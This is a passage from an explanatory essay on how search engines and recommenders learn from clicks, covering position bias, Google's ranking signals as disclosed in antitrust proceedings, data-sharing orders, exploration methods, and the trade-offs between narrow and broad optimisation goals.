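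Even correct weights can give unstable results. Suppose two pages each appeal to 30% of the people who see them, and each appears 1,000 times. If people see the first page 90% of the time, it gets about 270 clicks, and its estimated appeal will typically be within 2 percentage points of the true value. If they see the second only 1% of the time, it gets about three clicks, each weighted by 100, so one click more or less moves the estimate by 10 percentage points. Joachims and colleagues found that unweighted clicks gave better rankings when the dataset was small.

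The usual remedy is clipping, which raises any chance below a threshold to that threshold. This adds a little bias but makes the results steadier. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), a paper on ranking advertisements, divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights, which also steadies it.

### When a log fits opposite answers

More data doesn't always show which page should rank first. Suppose page A always appears first and page B always appears second, with click-through rates of 27% and 15%. Suppose also that people see first place 90% of the time, so A's appeal is 0.3. If they see second place 30% of the time, B's appeal is 0.5 and B should come first. If they see it 90% of the time, B's appeal is about 0.17 and A should come first. Both explanations fit the log perfectly, however many searches it contains. Showing B in first place for a while would reveal which is right, because its click-through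 rate there would be 45% under the first explanation and 15% under the second.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether engineers can recover the relative relevance of pages from a click log. The test uses a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots whenever the same page (or one with identical features) has appeared in both positions. If the position-based model is right and the click rates are accurate, engineers can recover relative relevance if and only if the lines join all the dots into a single network.

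In a simulation with two disconnected groups of positions, three common methods predicted clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.58 to 0.83 with true relevance. After a page was swapped between the groups, the correlation rose to at least 0.98. Excellent click prediction therefore doesn't show that a ranker has learned which pages are relevant.

The problem gets worse as engineers describe attention more realistically. In TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, Chen and colleagues accounted for each result's type as well as its position, and counted 20,704 separate conditions in 2,900 disconnected groups. They could connect the groups by treating similar conditions as identical, but this introduces some error.

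Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that two-tower models don't need exact swaps if pages with similar features appear at different ranks. They also explain why, in earlier research, these models got worse as the ranker that collected the clicks got better. The old ranker does no harm if the new model can describe users' behaviour correctly. But if the old ranker put official sites first under an unrecorded business rule, first-place results would get more clicks than their known features explain, and the new model could attribute the extra clicks to position.

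Showing some results in random order and reweighting the data reduced this effect in their simulations, but some error remained because the model was still wrong. Companies normally want to show users the best ranking they can produce, so their logs may be poorly suited to training the next one.

Most methods estimate each page's relevance as a single number, without showing how well the data support it. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) instead train a neural network to produce a range of plausible values. They show that, in theory, their training objective is highest when every range shrinks to a single point, however uncertain the relevance is, so the width of a range is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

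### Results on Baidu's clicks

Baidu's public dataset allows a harder test, because researchers can train on real clicks and then compare the rankings with expert judgements. In the original 2022 experiments, four correction methods did no better overall than training on uncorrected clicks. In their 2024 reproduction, Hager and colleagues found that a random order of the test pages scored higher than every ranker in those experiments, and that more than 20% of the documents were placeholders without useful content. The original team had also taken its estimates of position bias from a software library instead of measuring them on Baidu's data.

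Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and repeated the comparison. For rankers that reordered results using fixed features, the corrections mattered far less than the choice of features and training penalty. They also trained six language models from scratch on clicks. The scores below add up the experts' ratings of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower places. A random order scores about 6.69.

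| Training penalty | Uncorrected clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each page judged separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 (two-tower) |
| Whole lists compared | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 (dual learning) |

The best click-trained model used no correction, and inverse propensity weighting made both kinds of model worse. Even with its default settings, BM25, an old word-matching formula, ranked the pages better than every click-trained model in the study.

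A lack of position bias can't explain this, since four ways of estimating the bias gave similar, strong effects. Hager and colleagues also take that agreement as evidence that relevance can be separated from position in this log. This is reasonable but not conclusive. As they acknowledge, pages in the log probably changed rank for reasons it doesn't record, so all four estimates could share an error.

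People's attention may depend on more than position. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) notes that the dataset records each result's height on the screen and whether it is a video, an image or an advertisement. The corrections in the 2024 study used none of this information.

Another likely cause is the difference between the training and test pages. The clicks cover only the ten results that Baidu showed, while the experts rated pages drawn from the top 1,000 candidates. Only 12.7% of the test queries occur in the training data. A ranker trained only on pages good enough for Baidu's first page gets few examples of bad ones. That would help explain BM25's success, since matching words is a decent way to reject off-topic pages.

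Newer work has improved the scores modestly. *RewardRank* (2025) trains on whether a list of results received any click at all. It scores 8.42, compared with 8.23 for the best uncorrected reranker from the 2024 study and 7.88 for the better of two weighted ones. Its objective is slightly broader than a click on one particular result, because a click on any result counts, but it still treats a search that ends without a click as a failure. The uncorrected language model in the table scored 8.48, though with a different design. The CLAX experiments suggest that more detailed click models can also rank better than two-tower models.

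These results may differ from the earlier successes partly because the rankings were judged differently. Users' clicks decided which ranking won in the tests on Striver, the Cornell library site and the engine for scientific articles, while experts judged the rankings on Baidu's data. Joachims argues that interleaving agrees with human judgements if people click relevant links more often and nothing else about the links affects their choice. A snippet that makes its page look better than it is violates that condition, and the extra clicks it attracts would raise a ranker's score both in training and in the interleaved test.

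## How much weight working search engines give to clicks

In most of these experiments, clicks were the whole training target. A search company can give clicks less weight, and it seldom discloses how much they get. Google's choice is partly public because of an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020, in which the company's engineers explained a good deal about how its ranker works. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising.

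Nearly everyone who described the ranker had an interest in the outcome of the case. The plaintiffs argued that Google's contracts for default placement kept users, and therefore user data, away from rival engines, an argument that depended on the data being valuable. Google had reason to credit its engineers rather than the data. Microsoft, whose executives also testified, owns Bing and would benefit from access to Google's data. Two of the most detailed accounts are notes of calls that Google engineers held with the company's trial lawyers and an expert witness in early 2025, when Google was opposing proposals to make it share data. The notes are not sworn testimony, and the published versions leave out confidential details.

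### Navboost, topicality and quality

Google's ranker draws on more than 100 measurements, or raw signals, according to the Justice Department's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Navboost, which uses clicks most directly, is a table of how often people who typed a given query clicked a given page over the most recent 13 months, broken down by location and device type. Google can use it to look up the pages people chose for a query or the queries that led people to a page.

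For some queries, what people want depends on their device. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), Nayak, a vice president for search, gave the example of "Bank of America". Someone who types it on a desktop computer probably wants online banking, while someone with a phone is more likely to want a cash machine. Nayak recalled a study in which about 6% of queries leaned towards phones and another 6% towards desktops.

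Navboost was evidently important to Google at one time. *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, which presents the plaintiffs' side, quotes an internal document that credits Navboost with having "single-handedly given us the quality lead we have over Yahoo".

Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent many years developing Navboost, described other parts of the ranker in the Justice Department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Three basic signals, known as A, B and C, feed an estimate of how well a page matches the query, called topicality. A stands for anchors, the links that point to the page. B is the body, the words on the page. C is clicks, which historically meant how long people stayed on a page before returning to the results, so it was closer to dwell time than to a click count. (The notes list Navboost both under C and as a separate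 part of the final score, so its exact place is unclear.)

A separate score, Q*, estimates a page's quality, mainly its trustworthiness. It depends mostly on the site and usually stays the same whatever the query. One of its inputs is PageRank, an early Google signal based on links, which Kim described as a page's distance from a source known to be good. A page can therefore match the query and attract plenty of clicks but still rank below a page from a more trustworthy site.

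Nayak explained how raw signals combine into higher-level ones. Each higher-level signal is a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$S = w_1\log s_1 + w_2\log s_2 + \dots$$

Logarithms shrink the advantage of extreme values. Suppose three recipe pages have 60, 90 and 6,000 clicks, the last because of a sensational title. On raw counts, the second page leads the first by 30 clicks and the third leads it by 5,940, which is 198 times as much. On natural logarithms, the two leads are 0.41 and 4.6, so the third page's lead is only about 11 times as large. If Google treats click counts like its other raw signals, the logarithm gives some protection against the very large discrepancies that make Goodhart's law severe. Kim described a similar method, in which engineers pass a signal through an S-shaped curve and choose its threshold. Well past the threshold, the curve is nearly flat, so further clicks add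 almost nothing.

### Clicks as evidence, ratings as the target

Google chooses many of the ranker's settings by how highly human raters score the results. Its main measure of search quality is the Information Satisfaction score, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines raters' judgements of relevance and reliability. Nayak told the court that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point.

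*Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), prepared for the plaintiffs, lists how ratings are used in six components of the ranker. Google chooses the settings in Navboost's formulas to maximise IS ratings. RankBrain and DeepRank, neural networks that estimate how well a page's text answers a query, get further training on ratings. RankEmbed, which represents queries and pages as points in a space and finds pages near the query, learns from both click logs and ratings.

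In the training formula given earlier, $x_i$ stood for the features of a page and $y_i$ for its label. Google puts clicks mostly into $x$, as evidence about a page, and ratings into $y$, as the target. Training then gives clicks weight only as far as they help produce rankings that raters like. If sensational titles drew people to pages that raters disliked, training would shift weight to other signals. The researchers who worked with Baidu's logs put clicks into $y$, which may partly explain why their models ranked pages so poorly by experts' standards while Google found clicks so useful.

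Ratings are a proxy too. Internal Google documents that Oard quotes warn that IS only approximates usefulness, that raters may not understand technical queries, and that they don't always notice when a query calls for fresh results. User data can fill some of these gaps. One document from 2018 uses the query "nice pictures" as an example. On most days, people presumably want attractive images, but on the day of an attack in Nice, France, they wanted news and pictures from the city, and raters could hardly have made that judgement in time. Instant Glue, a system that collects users' reactions from the past 24 hours with a delay of about ten minutes, would remove the usual block of images in response.

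### Why Google does not simply predict clicks

According to the notes of Nayak's call, Google avoids simply "predicting clicks" because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for a better user experience. An early Google signal, in effect a click-through rate, had the second problem because it suffered from position bias. Nayak gave the example of the query "currency conversion", where the first result may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet the signal would help keep it first. A Google engineer later developed a version that took position into account.

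This measure was about as narrow as an objective can be, but it still had the unwanted effect of entrenching Google's existing rankings.

In another of Nayak's anecdotes, reports had appeared that Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" led to a Holocaust denier, and Google changed its ranking to put reliable pages first. The notes don't include a cause for the original result. Topicality alone would not have prevented it, since a denier's page is on topic. Clicks might not have helped either, if many people who type that question are curious about denial. The ranker needed a stronger measure of trustworthiness. Adding one improves the objective's coverage without making it broader, because the ranker still scores one page for one query and gains no new means of raising the score.

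Nayak also pointed out that whether variety in the results is helpful depends on the query. A search for "Michael Jordan" can usefully return results about several people with that name, but a mixture of answers about whether the Holocaust occurred would mislead people.

Kim gave a more practical reason for limiting automatic learning. Engineers want to know what to fix when something breaks, so they set almost every signal by hand, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank. In the extreme case, this means an engineer looks at the data and picks a midpoint, but for most signals it means Google fits a curve to page content, clicks and ratings.

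Google has accepted less transparency in ranking where the gains were large. Nayak testified that the company used little machine learning in ranking before 2015, because engineers wanted to understand every failure. RankBrain, introduced that year, brought the biggest improvement Nayak could remember from a single launch, and DeepRank later brought the biggest since RankBrain. Engineers have tried to recover some of the lost transparency by breaking DeepRank's output into parts that resemble the older signals.

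### What the record shows about Bing

Kim contrasted Google's approach with Microsoft's, saying that Microsoft builds very complex systems that use machine learning to optimise functions. Kim said this makes faults hard for Microsoft's engineers to find and fix, and that deep learning has made the problem worse. This is a competitor's opinion about engineering style, and it does not establish how much weight Bing's ranker gives to clicks. The Microsoft experiments described earlier show that the company does not judge searches by clicks alone.

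Microsoft's executives said they needed more user data. In testimony quoted in *Here's Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said that more queries bring better quality "by definition", and a colleague said that "data is everything". Both had a commercial reason to say so, but the difference in scale is real. Mehta found that 13 months of Google's user data equals more than 17 years of Bing's. The court also cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct query phrases, in which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

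### A test of what user data are worth

Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google, tried to measure how much of the company's lead over Bing comes from user data. Google retrained six components of its ranker on less user data, and raters scored the results. Their IS scores differed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, while the gap between Google and Bing was 3.924 points. On those figures, the extra data would explain about 3% of Google's lead.

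Oard objected to both numbers. The experiment left out many uses of user data, including spelling correction, indexing and the placement of features such as images and maps. The score gives the first result full weight, the second half, the third a third and so on, so when a map or an answer box takes the top places, a change in the ordinary links below barely affects the score. Google trains its ranker on IS and Bing does not, so the measured gap between the two probably overstates Google's real advantage, an example of Goodhart's law. Raters also judged the phone versions of both engines, although a Google document from 2020 described the two as comparable on desktop computers.

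The test could not measure some benefits. A frozen copy of the ranker can't react to today's news, and the test missed the ideas for improvements that engineers get from studying users' behaviour. Oard also reported a substantial effect on rare queries, which an average over all queries would partly hide. These objections make 3% look too low, but they don't establish the right figure.

The court's conclusion was closer to Oard's. Its remedies ruling, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, describes user data as "a critical input" at every stage of the search process. Crawlers use data on popular sites to decide where to go and how often to return. Queries show what the index needs to cover, the engine learns to recognise misspellings from users' own corrections, and clicks feed Navboost. Newer language models use far fewer examples, but the court found that they have not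 replaced Navboost.

The engineers' account can also be accurate, since clicks may be essential as evidence even though Google does not make them the goal. At trial, Nayak conceded part of the court's point. He agreed that pages people have found useful should stay in the index, but added that a great many pages worth keeping have no recorded interactions.

### Orders to share the data

On September 2, 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share search data with competitors, including records of users' interactions (California Insider, *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*). Under the ruling, these records include what people click, how long they hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they come back from a page. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's December *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) dealt with the drafting of the judgment.

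Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want stricter limits on Google's payments to companies such as Apple, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google maintains it won its position through legitimate competition. The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

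The European Union had already required something similar. Its Digital Markets Act obliges Google to offer rival engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views. Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024 but attracted very little interest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. The records were on average four and a half months old when they arrived. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries. This selection was close to the worst possible for a small engine, which already has some clicks of its own on popular queries but may have none on rare ones.

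On July 16, 2026, the Commission specified what Google must provide:

- **Contents:** queries, the language and type of device, the positions of results, and what people did with them. Ranges replace exact durations, so a recipient could still tell a quick return from a long visit.
- **Recipients:** search engines and AI chatbots with search functions, for up to five years each, if they pass independent audits.
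- **Timing and price:** data at least seven days old, at a price based on the cost of sharing them.
- **Privacy:** Google removes unusually long queries and those with rare words, which Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, defines as words that fewer than 50 people have used. Each remaining record must belong to a group of at least 1,000 users who share a location, device type and language.

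The privacy rules still exclude some of the rare queries that smaller engines most need.

Recipients may not use the data to replicate Google's results systematically. Both engineers had warned of this in their calls. Kim said that clicks, queries and web addresses would let a rival work out the main parts of the ranker, and Nayak said that even hundreds of examples would help. Even if clicks are a poor proxy, as Google says, the logs also show where Google ranked each page, and that order reflects the raters' judgements and the engineers' repairs. A rival that trained a ranker to imitate that order would copy much of Google's objective as well as learn from its users.

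Google must begin sharing search data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google has challenged the order at the EU's General Court, and The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that it also asked for a suspension. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) that the order would expose people's private searches without adequate anonymisation. The rival engine DuckDuckGo complains that recipients must pass external audits, but nobody outside Google audits the cost and filtering figures it reports (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026).

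### AI answers and the supply of clicks

By the time rivals receive these data, many searches may produce fewer clicks than they used to. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, described earlier, AI-written overviews cut clicks to outside websites from 0.61 to 0.38 per search.

At those rates, Google needs about 1.6 searches with an overview to collect as many clicks as one search without it. The loss hardly matters for a query that millions of people type. But if only 50 people type a query in 13 months, the expected number of clicks falls from about 30 to 19, and those clicks are spread over several pages. A smaller engine would have this problem with many more queries.

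Because Navboost uses clicks collected over a long period, overviews could also skew its comparisons between older and newer pages. If overviews began to appear for a query six months ago, a page that collected most of its clicks before then will look better than an equally good page published since, unless Google adjusts for the change. The remaining clicks may also mean something different, because people who click after reading an overview may want more detail than other searchers, or may doubt the answer they have just read.

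Google can reduce its dependence on clicks to some extent. Nayak said that Google's machine-learning models have used shorter periods of data, such as 90 or 60 days, and that Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month. But RankEmbed can perform poorly on rare queries, where clicks are also scarcest. Google also records hovers, scrolls and swipes, which its Glue system combines with clicks to decide which features to show and where to put them. But when someone scrolls through an overview and leaves, the log contains very little about which of the pages below it would have helped most.

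## What a narrow goal fails to learn

A searcher who reads an overview and leaves is an extreme case of a general problem. A ranker rewarded only for immediate clicks gets no information about results that people never saw, what they did with a page after opening it, or whether they came back the next month. Engineers can fill the first two gaps without making the goal much broader. The third gap is harder to fill and is a strong reason to choose broad goals.

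### Results that nobody sees

In the two-page example, whichever page comes first gets more clicks, so a ranker that sorts by raw clicks never changes the order. This is a bad outcome even if only clicks matter, because 1,000 searches produce 420 clicks in total with A on top and would produce 540 with B on top. Inverse propensity weighting would correct this mistake, but it can't help a page that nobody sees.

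The remedy is exploration, in which the engine shows some results of uncertain value to learn about them. Suppose it puts an unknown page above A for 50 searches. If the page is poor and appeals to only 10% of the people who see it, those searches produce 9 clicks instead of 15, a loss of 6. If the page is as good as B, the engine learns this and gains 120 clicks on every 1,000 later searches. On a popular query, exploration would gain more clicks than it lost even if nine out of ten unknown pages were poor. On a query that only 50 people type in a year, one such test would use up the whole year's searches. Exploration also gives some searchers a poor page so that others can get better results later.

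Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to decide how long to try unfamiliar machines before settling on the one that has paid best. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an option at random a small, fixed share of the time. Upper-confidence-bound methods raise an option's score by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about that option.

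Thompson sampling draws a random value from each page's range of plausible click rates, with likelier values coming up more often, and ranks the pages by the draws. Suppose one page has 100 clicks from 1,000 showings and another has 1 click from 20. The first page's true rate is very probably between 8% and 12%, while the second's could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. The second page would come first a little over a third of the time. As evidence accumulates, its range shrinks, and it either stays near the top or drops out.

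Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used a bandit method to choose stories for Yahoo's front page based on information about each reader and story. On a log of more than 33 million events, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit method that ignored this information, and its advantage was larger when data were scarcer. Both methods explored, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of exploration. But the objective, total clicks, was very narrow and still gave a reason to explore, so lock-in comes from maximising the next click instead of clicks over time.

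### Popular pages and new ones

Search researchers raised the problem of lock-in early, though they mostly studied links. For *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) copied 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the copies. The 20% of pages with the most incoming links in the first copy gained more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none.

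Some of this would presumably have happened without search engines, so Cho and Roy used a model to estimate how much difference the engines could make. If people browse only by following links at random, a page that is nine times as popular as another gets nine times as many visits. If everyone relies on one engine that ranks pages purely by popularity, the more popular page also gets a better position. Visits then grow with popularity to the power of 9/4, so the same page gets about 140 times as many. In the model, a new page of very high quality took about 66 times as long to become popular when people relied on the engine as when they followed links (1,650 units of time compared with 25).

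The real web is less lopsided than Cho and Roy's model predicts. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) collected traffic and link counts for 28,164 sites and found that traffic grew more slowly than the number of links, not faster as in the model. They attribute this to people typing very different queries, each matching only a small part of the web, so that a little-known site on a specific subject can still come first for that subject. This is a good answer to the worry about the web as a whole, but it doesn't show how easily a new page can displace an old one on the same query, which is the situation of pages A and B.

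Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed mixing a few unvisited pages into the results at random, with an option to leave the top result alone. They tested a simpler version on a website that ranked several thousand pages of jokes and quotations by how funny earlier visitors had found them. One group of visitors got a ranking with new pages inserted just below 20th place, and the other got a strict popularity ranking. The test ran for 45 days with 962 volunteers, and the share of votes that rated a page funny was about 60% higher in the first group.

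Jokes suit exploration because people can judge one in seconds and a bad one does no harm. But many new web pages are poor, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge, so a search engine has to limit how many new pages it promotes.

### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

An ordinary live experiment may show a company only the downside of exploration. The experiment splits users into two groups, but both are shown items from the same collection. If exploration turns up an excellent video, the ordinary ranker can learn from the new data and show the video to everyone. Both groups then benefit, so the gain cancels out in the comparison, but only the exploration group was shown the videos that turned out to be poor.

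In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the items as well as the users. On one of the largest short-video platforms, they paired, for example, 5% of users with their own 5% of the videos. In the exploration group, the system reserved some places for new and little-seen videos. A video no longer qualified for these places once it had received a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only the reactions it earned afterwards.

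With exploration, 119.4% more videos passed 100 such reactions within a week, and 58.5% more passed 1,000. Over three months, roughly 50% more videos passed each of the higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million, so exploration found future hits as well as videos with a small audience. The gap between the groups widened with time because creators in the exploration group made more videos that found an audience.

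Having more successful videos may not make viewers happier, so Su and colleagues tested the connection by hiding a random share of the collection from each user for four weeks. The number of people who had a satisfying experience on a given day, as predicted from survey answers, fell, and it fell further over the weeks. They infer that a larger collection of discoverable videos would help users, though they note the benefit could level off. More direct evidence comes from a six-week test of a form of Thompson sampling. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

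Results elsewhere have depended a good deal on how the company explores. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on YouTube Music's home page. When the researchers multiplied the scores of new releases by a fixed factor, listeners saw more new releases for a few days. Then other parts of the system reacted to how many of them listeners hadn't clicked, and pushed new releases back down.

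Raising each item's score in proportion to the model's uncertainty about it worked better. Engagement with the newest releases rose by 7.75% with no measurable loss of overall engagement, although the range of artists narrowed. Training the model to estimate its uncertainty, without using the estimates in the ranking, produced a rise of 5.32% that the researchers can't fully explain, so it's unclear how much of the 7.75% came from exploration. Giving uncertain items more weight in training also helped the newest releases, but it reduced the home page's total engagement by 0.40%.

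Correcting for position bias did not remove the need for exploration. It increased engagement with music that was new to the listener by 4.70% but reduced engagement with releases from the past week by 3.39%. The correction reduces distortion in the data on older songs, but it adds no information about songs that have hardly any data.

Random exploration had little effect on the video feed of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that it changed the number of new categories users encountered by 0.12% and the number of videos they viewed by −0.17%, neither distinguishable from zero. They attribute this to the ranker, which overestimated how much people would engage with unfamiliar items and ordered those items badly. They did better by showing items that the ranker had scored highly in the previous 30 days but that had never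 fitted on the screen. This raised the number of new categories by 3.47% without reducing views.

This exploration is cautious, however, because it gives a second chance to items with high scores but does nothing for a good item whose poor position has kept its score low.

### What happens after the click

Even a complete record of clicks would leave out what people did next. Online shops are a good place to study this because they can see whether a click led to a purchase.

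Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, ran such a test at Digitec Galaxus, the Swiss online retailer where they work. Each product page there has a row of up to 16 similar products. They trained three models to rank these products, using the same features but different labels. One model predicted clicks, one additions to the basket and one orders. Each learned from three million displayed products. For 12 days, starting on April 30, 2025, visitors saw the row ranked either by one of these models or, as a baseline, by a simple measure of similarity. Each of the four groups saw the row about 1.8 million times.

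Compared with the baseline, the model trained on orders slightly lowered the click-through rate and raised the order rate. It increased the value of sales more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks did. The click model did not even raise clicks measurably. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which measured similarity by which products people looked at in the same visit and so already captured most of what makes people click.

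All the models relied most on similarity. After that, the click model relied most on a product's ratings and traffic, while the order model relied most on whether the visitor had seen the product before and how well it had been selling. A product with excellent ratings may be worth a look even for someone who will never buy it, and clicks alone can't distinguish that interest from an intention to buy.

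The test covered one company for less than two weeks, and the researchers don't claim that the exact figures would hold elsewhere. They report that earlier tests in the company's shops gave consistent results. *Clicks Versus Conversion* also agrees with *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review of field tests, which found that gains in click-through rate often overstate a recommendation system's value, and that some algorithms increased people's interest without leading to downloads.

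An order is still a narrow objective, because it is one well-defined response to one product. The order model did better because its objective, though hardly any broader, covered more of what the shop cared about. It is less certain how well that objective covers what customers care about, since the value of sales doesn't show how many people regretted their purchases.

Search engines seldom have a signal as clear as a purchase to learn from. Someone who finds a good carrot cake recipe closes the page and starts baking, so the engine has to infer that the result was useful from dwell time, scrolling and the next query, which are ambiguous in the ways described earlier.

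### What happens weeks later

The longer the delay, the easier it is for a measure to point in the wrong direction. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked more advertisements, which now looked relatively good.

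Both figures were close to what Bing's executives wanted in the long run, which was a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

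A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user makes 20 queries a month, in 10 sessions of 2 queries each. If worse results push this up to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22 and the change looks like a success. If the user later gets fed up and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6. A two-week experiment may end before that drop and record only the rise.

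Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend increasing sessions per user, because they assume that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should fall, provided that people still find what they need. The first part, users per month, can't be used to judge an experiment, because the design determines how many users each group contains. The researchers reasonably expected people to leave a search engine that gives them bad results, but the bug itself did not show this.

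Many kinds of change can raise queries per user and revenue per user, including breaking the ranker, so these are not narrow objectives. Like clicks, though, they have a short horizon.

Advertising provides better evidence about the long run, because Google measured it. People who often see poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general, which researchers call ads blindness. Suppose 1,000 searches each show two advertisements, and people click each advertisement 5% of the time, for 100 clicks. Adding a weaker third one with a 4% rate brings the total to 140. If the extra clutter eventually makes people 40% less likely to click any advertisement, the total drops to 84. (These numbers are made up, but they show how a change can succeed in a short test and fail later.)

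This drift is hard to detect in a long experiment because the season and changes to the system can easily have larger effects. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways around the problem. In one, two groups see different advertisements for several months, and then both see the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned during those months.

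The other way gives results while the experiment is still running. Google shows the new selection of advertisements to one fixed group for months, and to a second group that it picks anew each day. Both groups see the same selection each day, but only the fixed group has had time to get used to it. In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click gradually rose or fell to a new level, depending on the quality of the advertisements they had been seeing.

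According to Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) in *Focus on the Long-Term*, the two aspects of quality that mattered were the relevance of the advertisement and the quality of the page it led to. The studies followed browsers through cookies, and people who keep the same cookies for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that any resulting error would be unlikely to vary so reliably with the quality of advertisements.

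Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing its search ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after the click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile results pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for both users and the business. A reward based on immediate ad clicks would not have favored that cut.

### The case for keeping the goal narrow

Despite these gaps, narrow goals have practical advantages, most obviously speed. A click arrives within seconds of the search, while each of Google's studies of ads blindness usually took about three months, so even Google ended up with very few data points. At its 2023 rate, the company launches about 1,200 changes to search in three months, and it can't wait that long to judge each one.

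Clicks are also easier to attribute. If someone makes 300 searches in three months, a click objective yields 300 pieces of feedback, each about one list of results. An objective based on whether that person still uses the engine at the end yields one piece of feedback about all 300 lists, and the outcome also depends on rival products, holidays and many other things. Running an experiment for longer doesn't always make its estimate of an effect more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that it didn't for several of Bing's key measures.

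A narrow measure also makes faults easier to find. Google's engineers, for example, could trace the "currency conversion" problem to position bias and correct for it. A fall in return visits gives them much less information about the cause.

A narrow goal can also go wrong in fewer ways. A ranker that can only reorder links to earn a click may favour misleading titles or keep an old page on top, but it can't gain much by making the whole list worse. In the Cornell experiment, for example, reversing Google's results reduced clicks. In a case like Bing's bug, clicks on ordinary results might well have revealed the problem when queries and revenue per user did not.

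Clicks are much more common than orders, so a small shop may have too few orders to train on. At Digitec Galaxus, additional click data no longer improved the click model, so having more clicks than orders was no longer an advantage.

In Google's work on advertisements, Hohnhold and O'Brien used the long studies to build a model that predicts a change's eventual effect from short-term measures. This suggests a compromise, since engineers can judge each new change quickly against a target that takes later behaviour into account. The predictions work for many changes to the choice and order of advertisements, but the effects of changes to page design have proved much harder to predict.

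### Why designers broaden the goal

To build a model like this, designers need to know which short-term measures lead to the long-term outcome, but they often have neither this knowledge nor the long studies needed to get it. A search engine can lose users because of misleading titles, stale pages, slow loading, too many advertisements or something no engineer has thought of. Adding a separate correction for each cause takes years and covers only the causes someone has already noticed.

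Rewarding an outcome that all of these causes affect is much simpler. If people come back less often, the number of sessions per user falls whatever the reason, so nobody has to list the reasons in advance. Kohavi and colleagues made that number a key part of how Bing judged its experiments. YouTube similarly shifted its recommendations from clicks towards watch time. The designers no longer had to specify how their systems should improve the outcome, so the systems could improve it in ways the designers would not have approved.

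## Why a broad goal produces side effects

### From clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that got many clicks. An uploader could do well with a lurid thumbnail and a misleading title, even if most viewers left within seconds. In 2012 the company began to favour videos that kept people watching, first in its suggestions and later in its search results. For suggestions, it counted the time people would spend on the suggested video and on the videos they watched after it.

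An example shows why this helped. Suppose two videos each appear 1,000 times. The first gets 100 clicks, but people watch for only 10 seconds on average, or about 17 minutes in total. The second gets 50 clicks, and people watch for 4 minutes on average, or 200 minutes in total. Ranking by clicks would put the first video ahead, even though people spent about 12 times as long watching the second.

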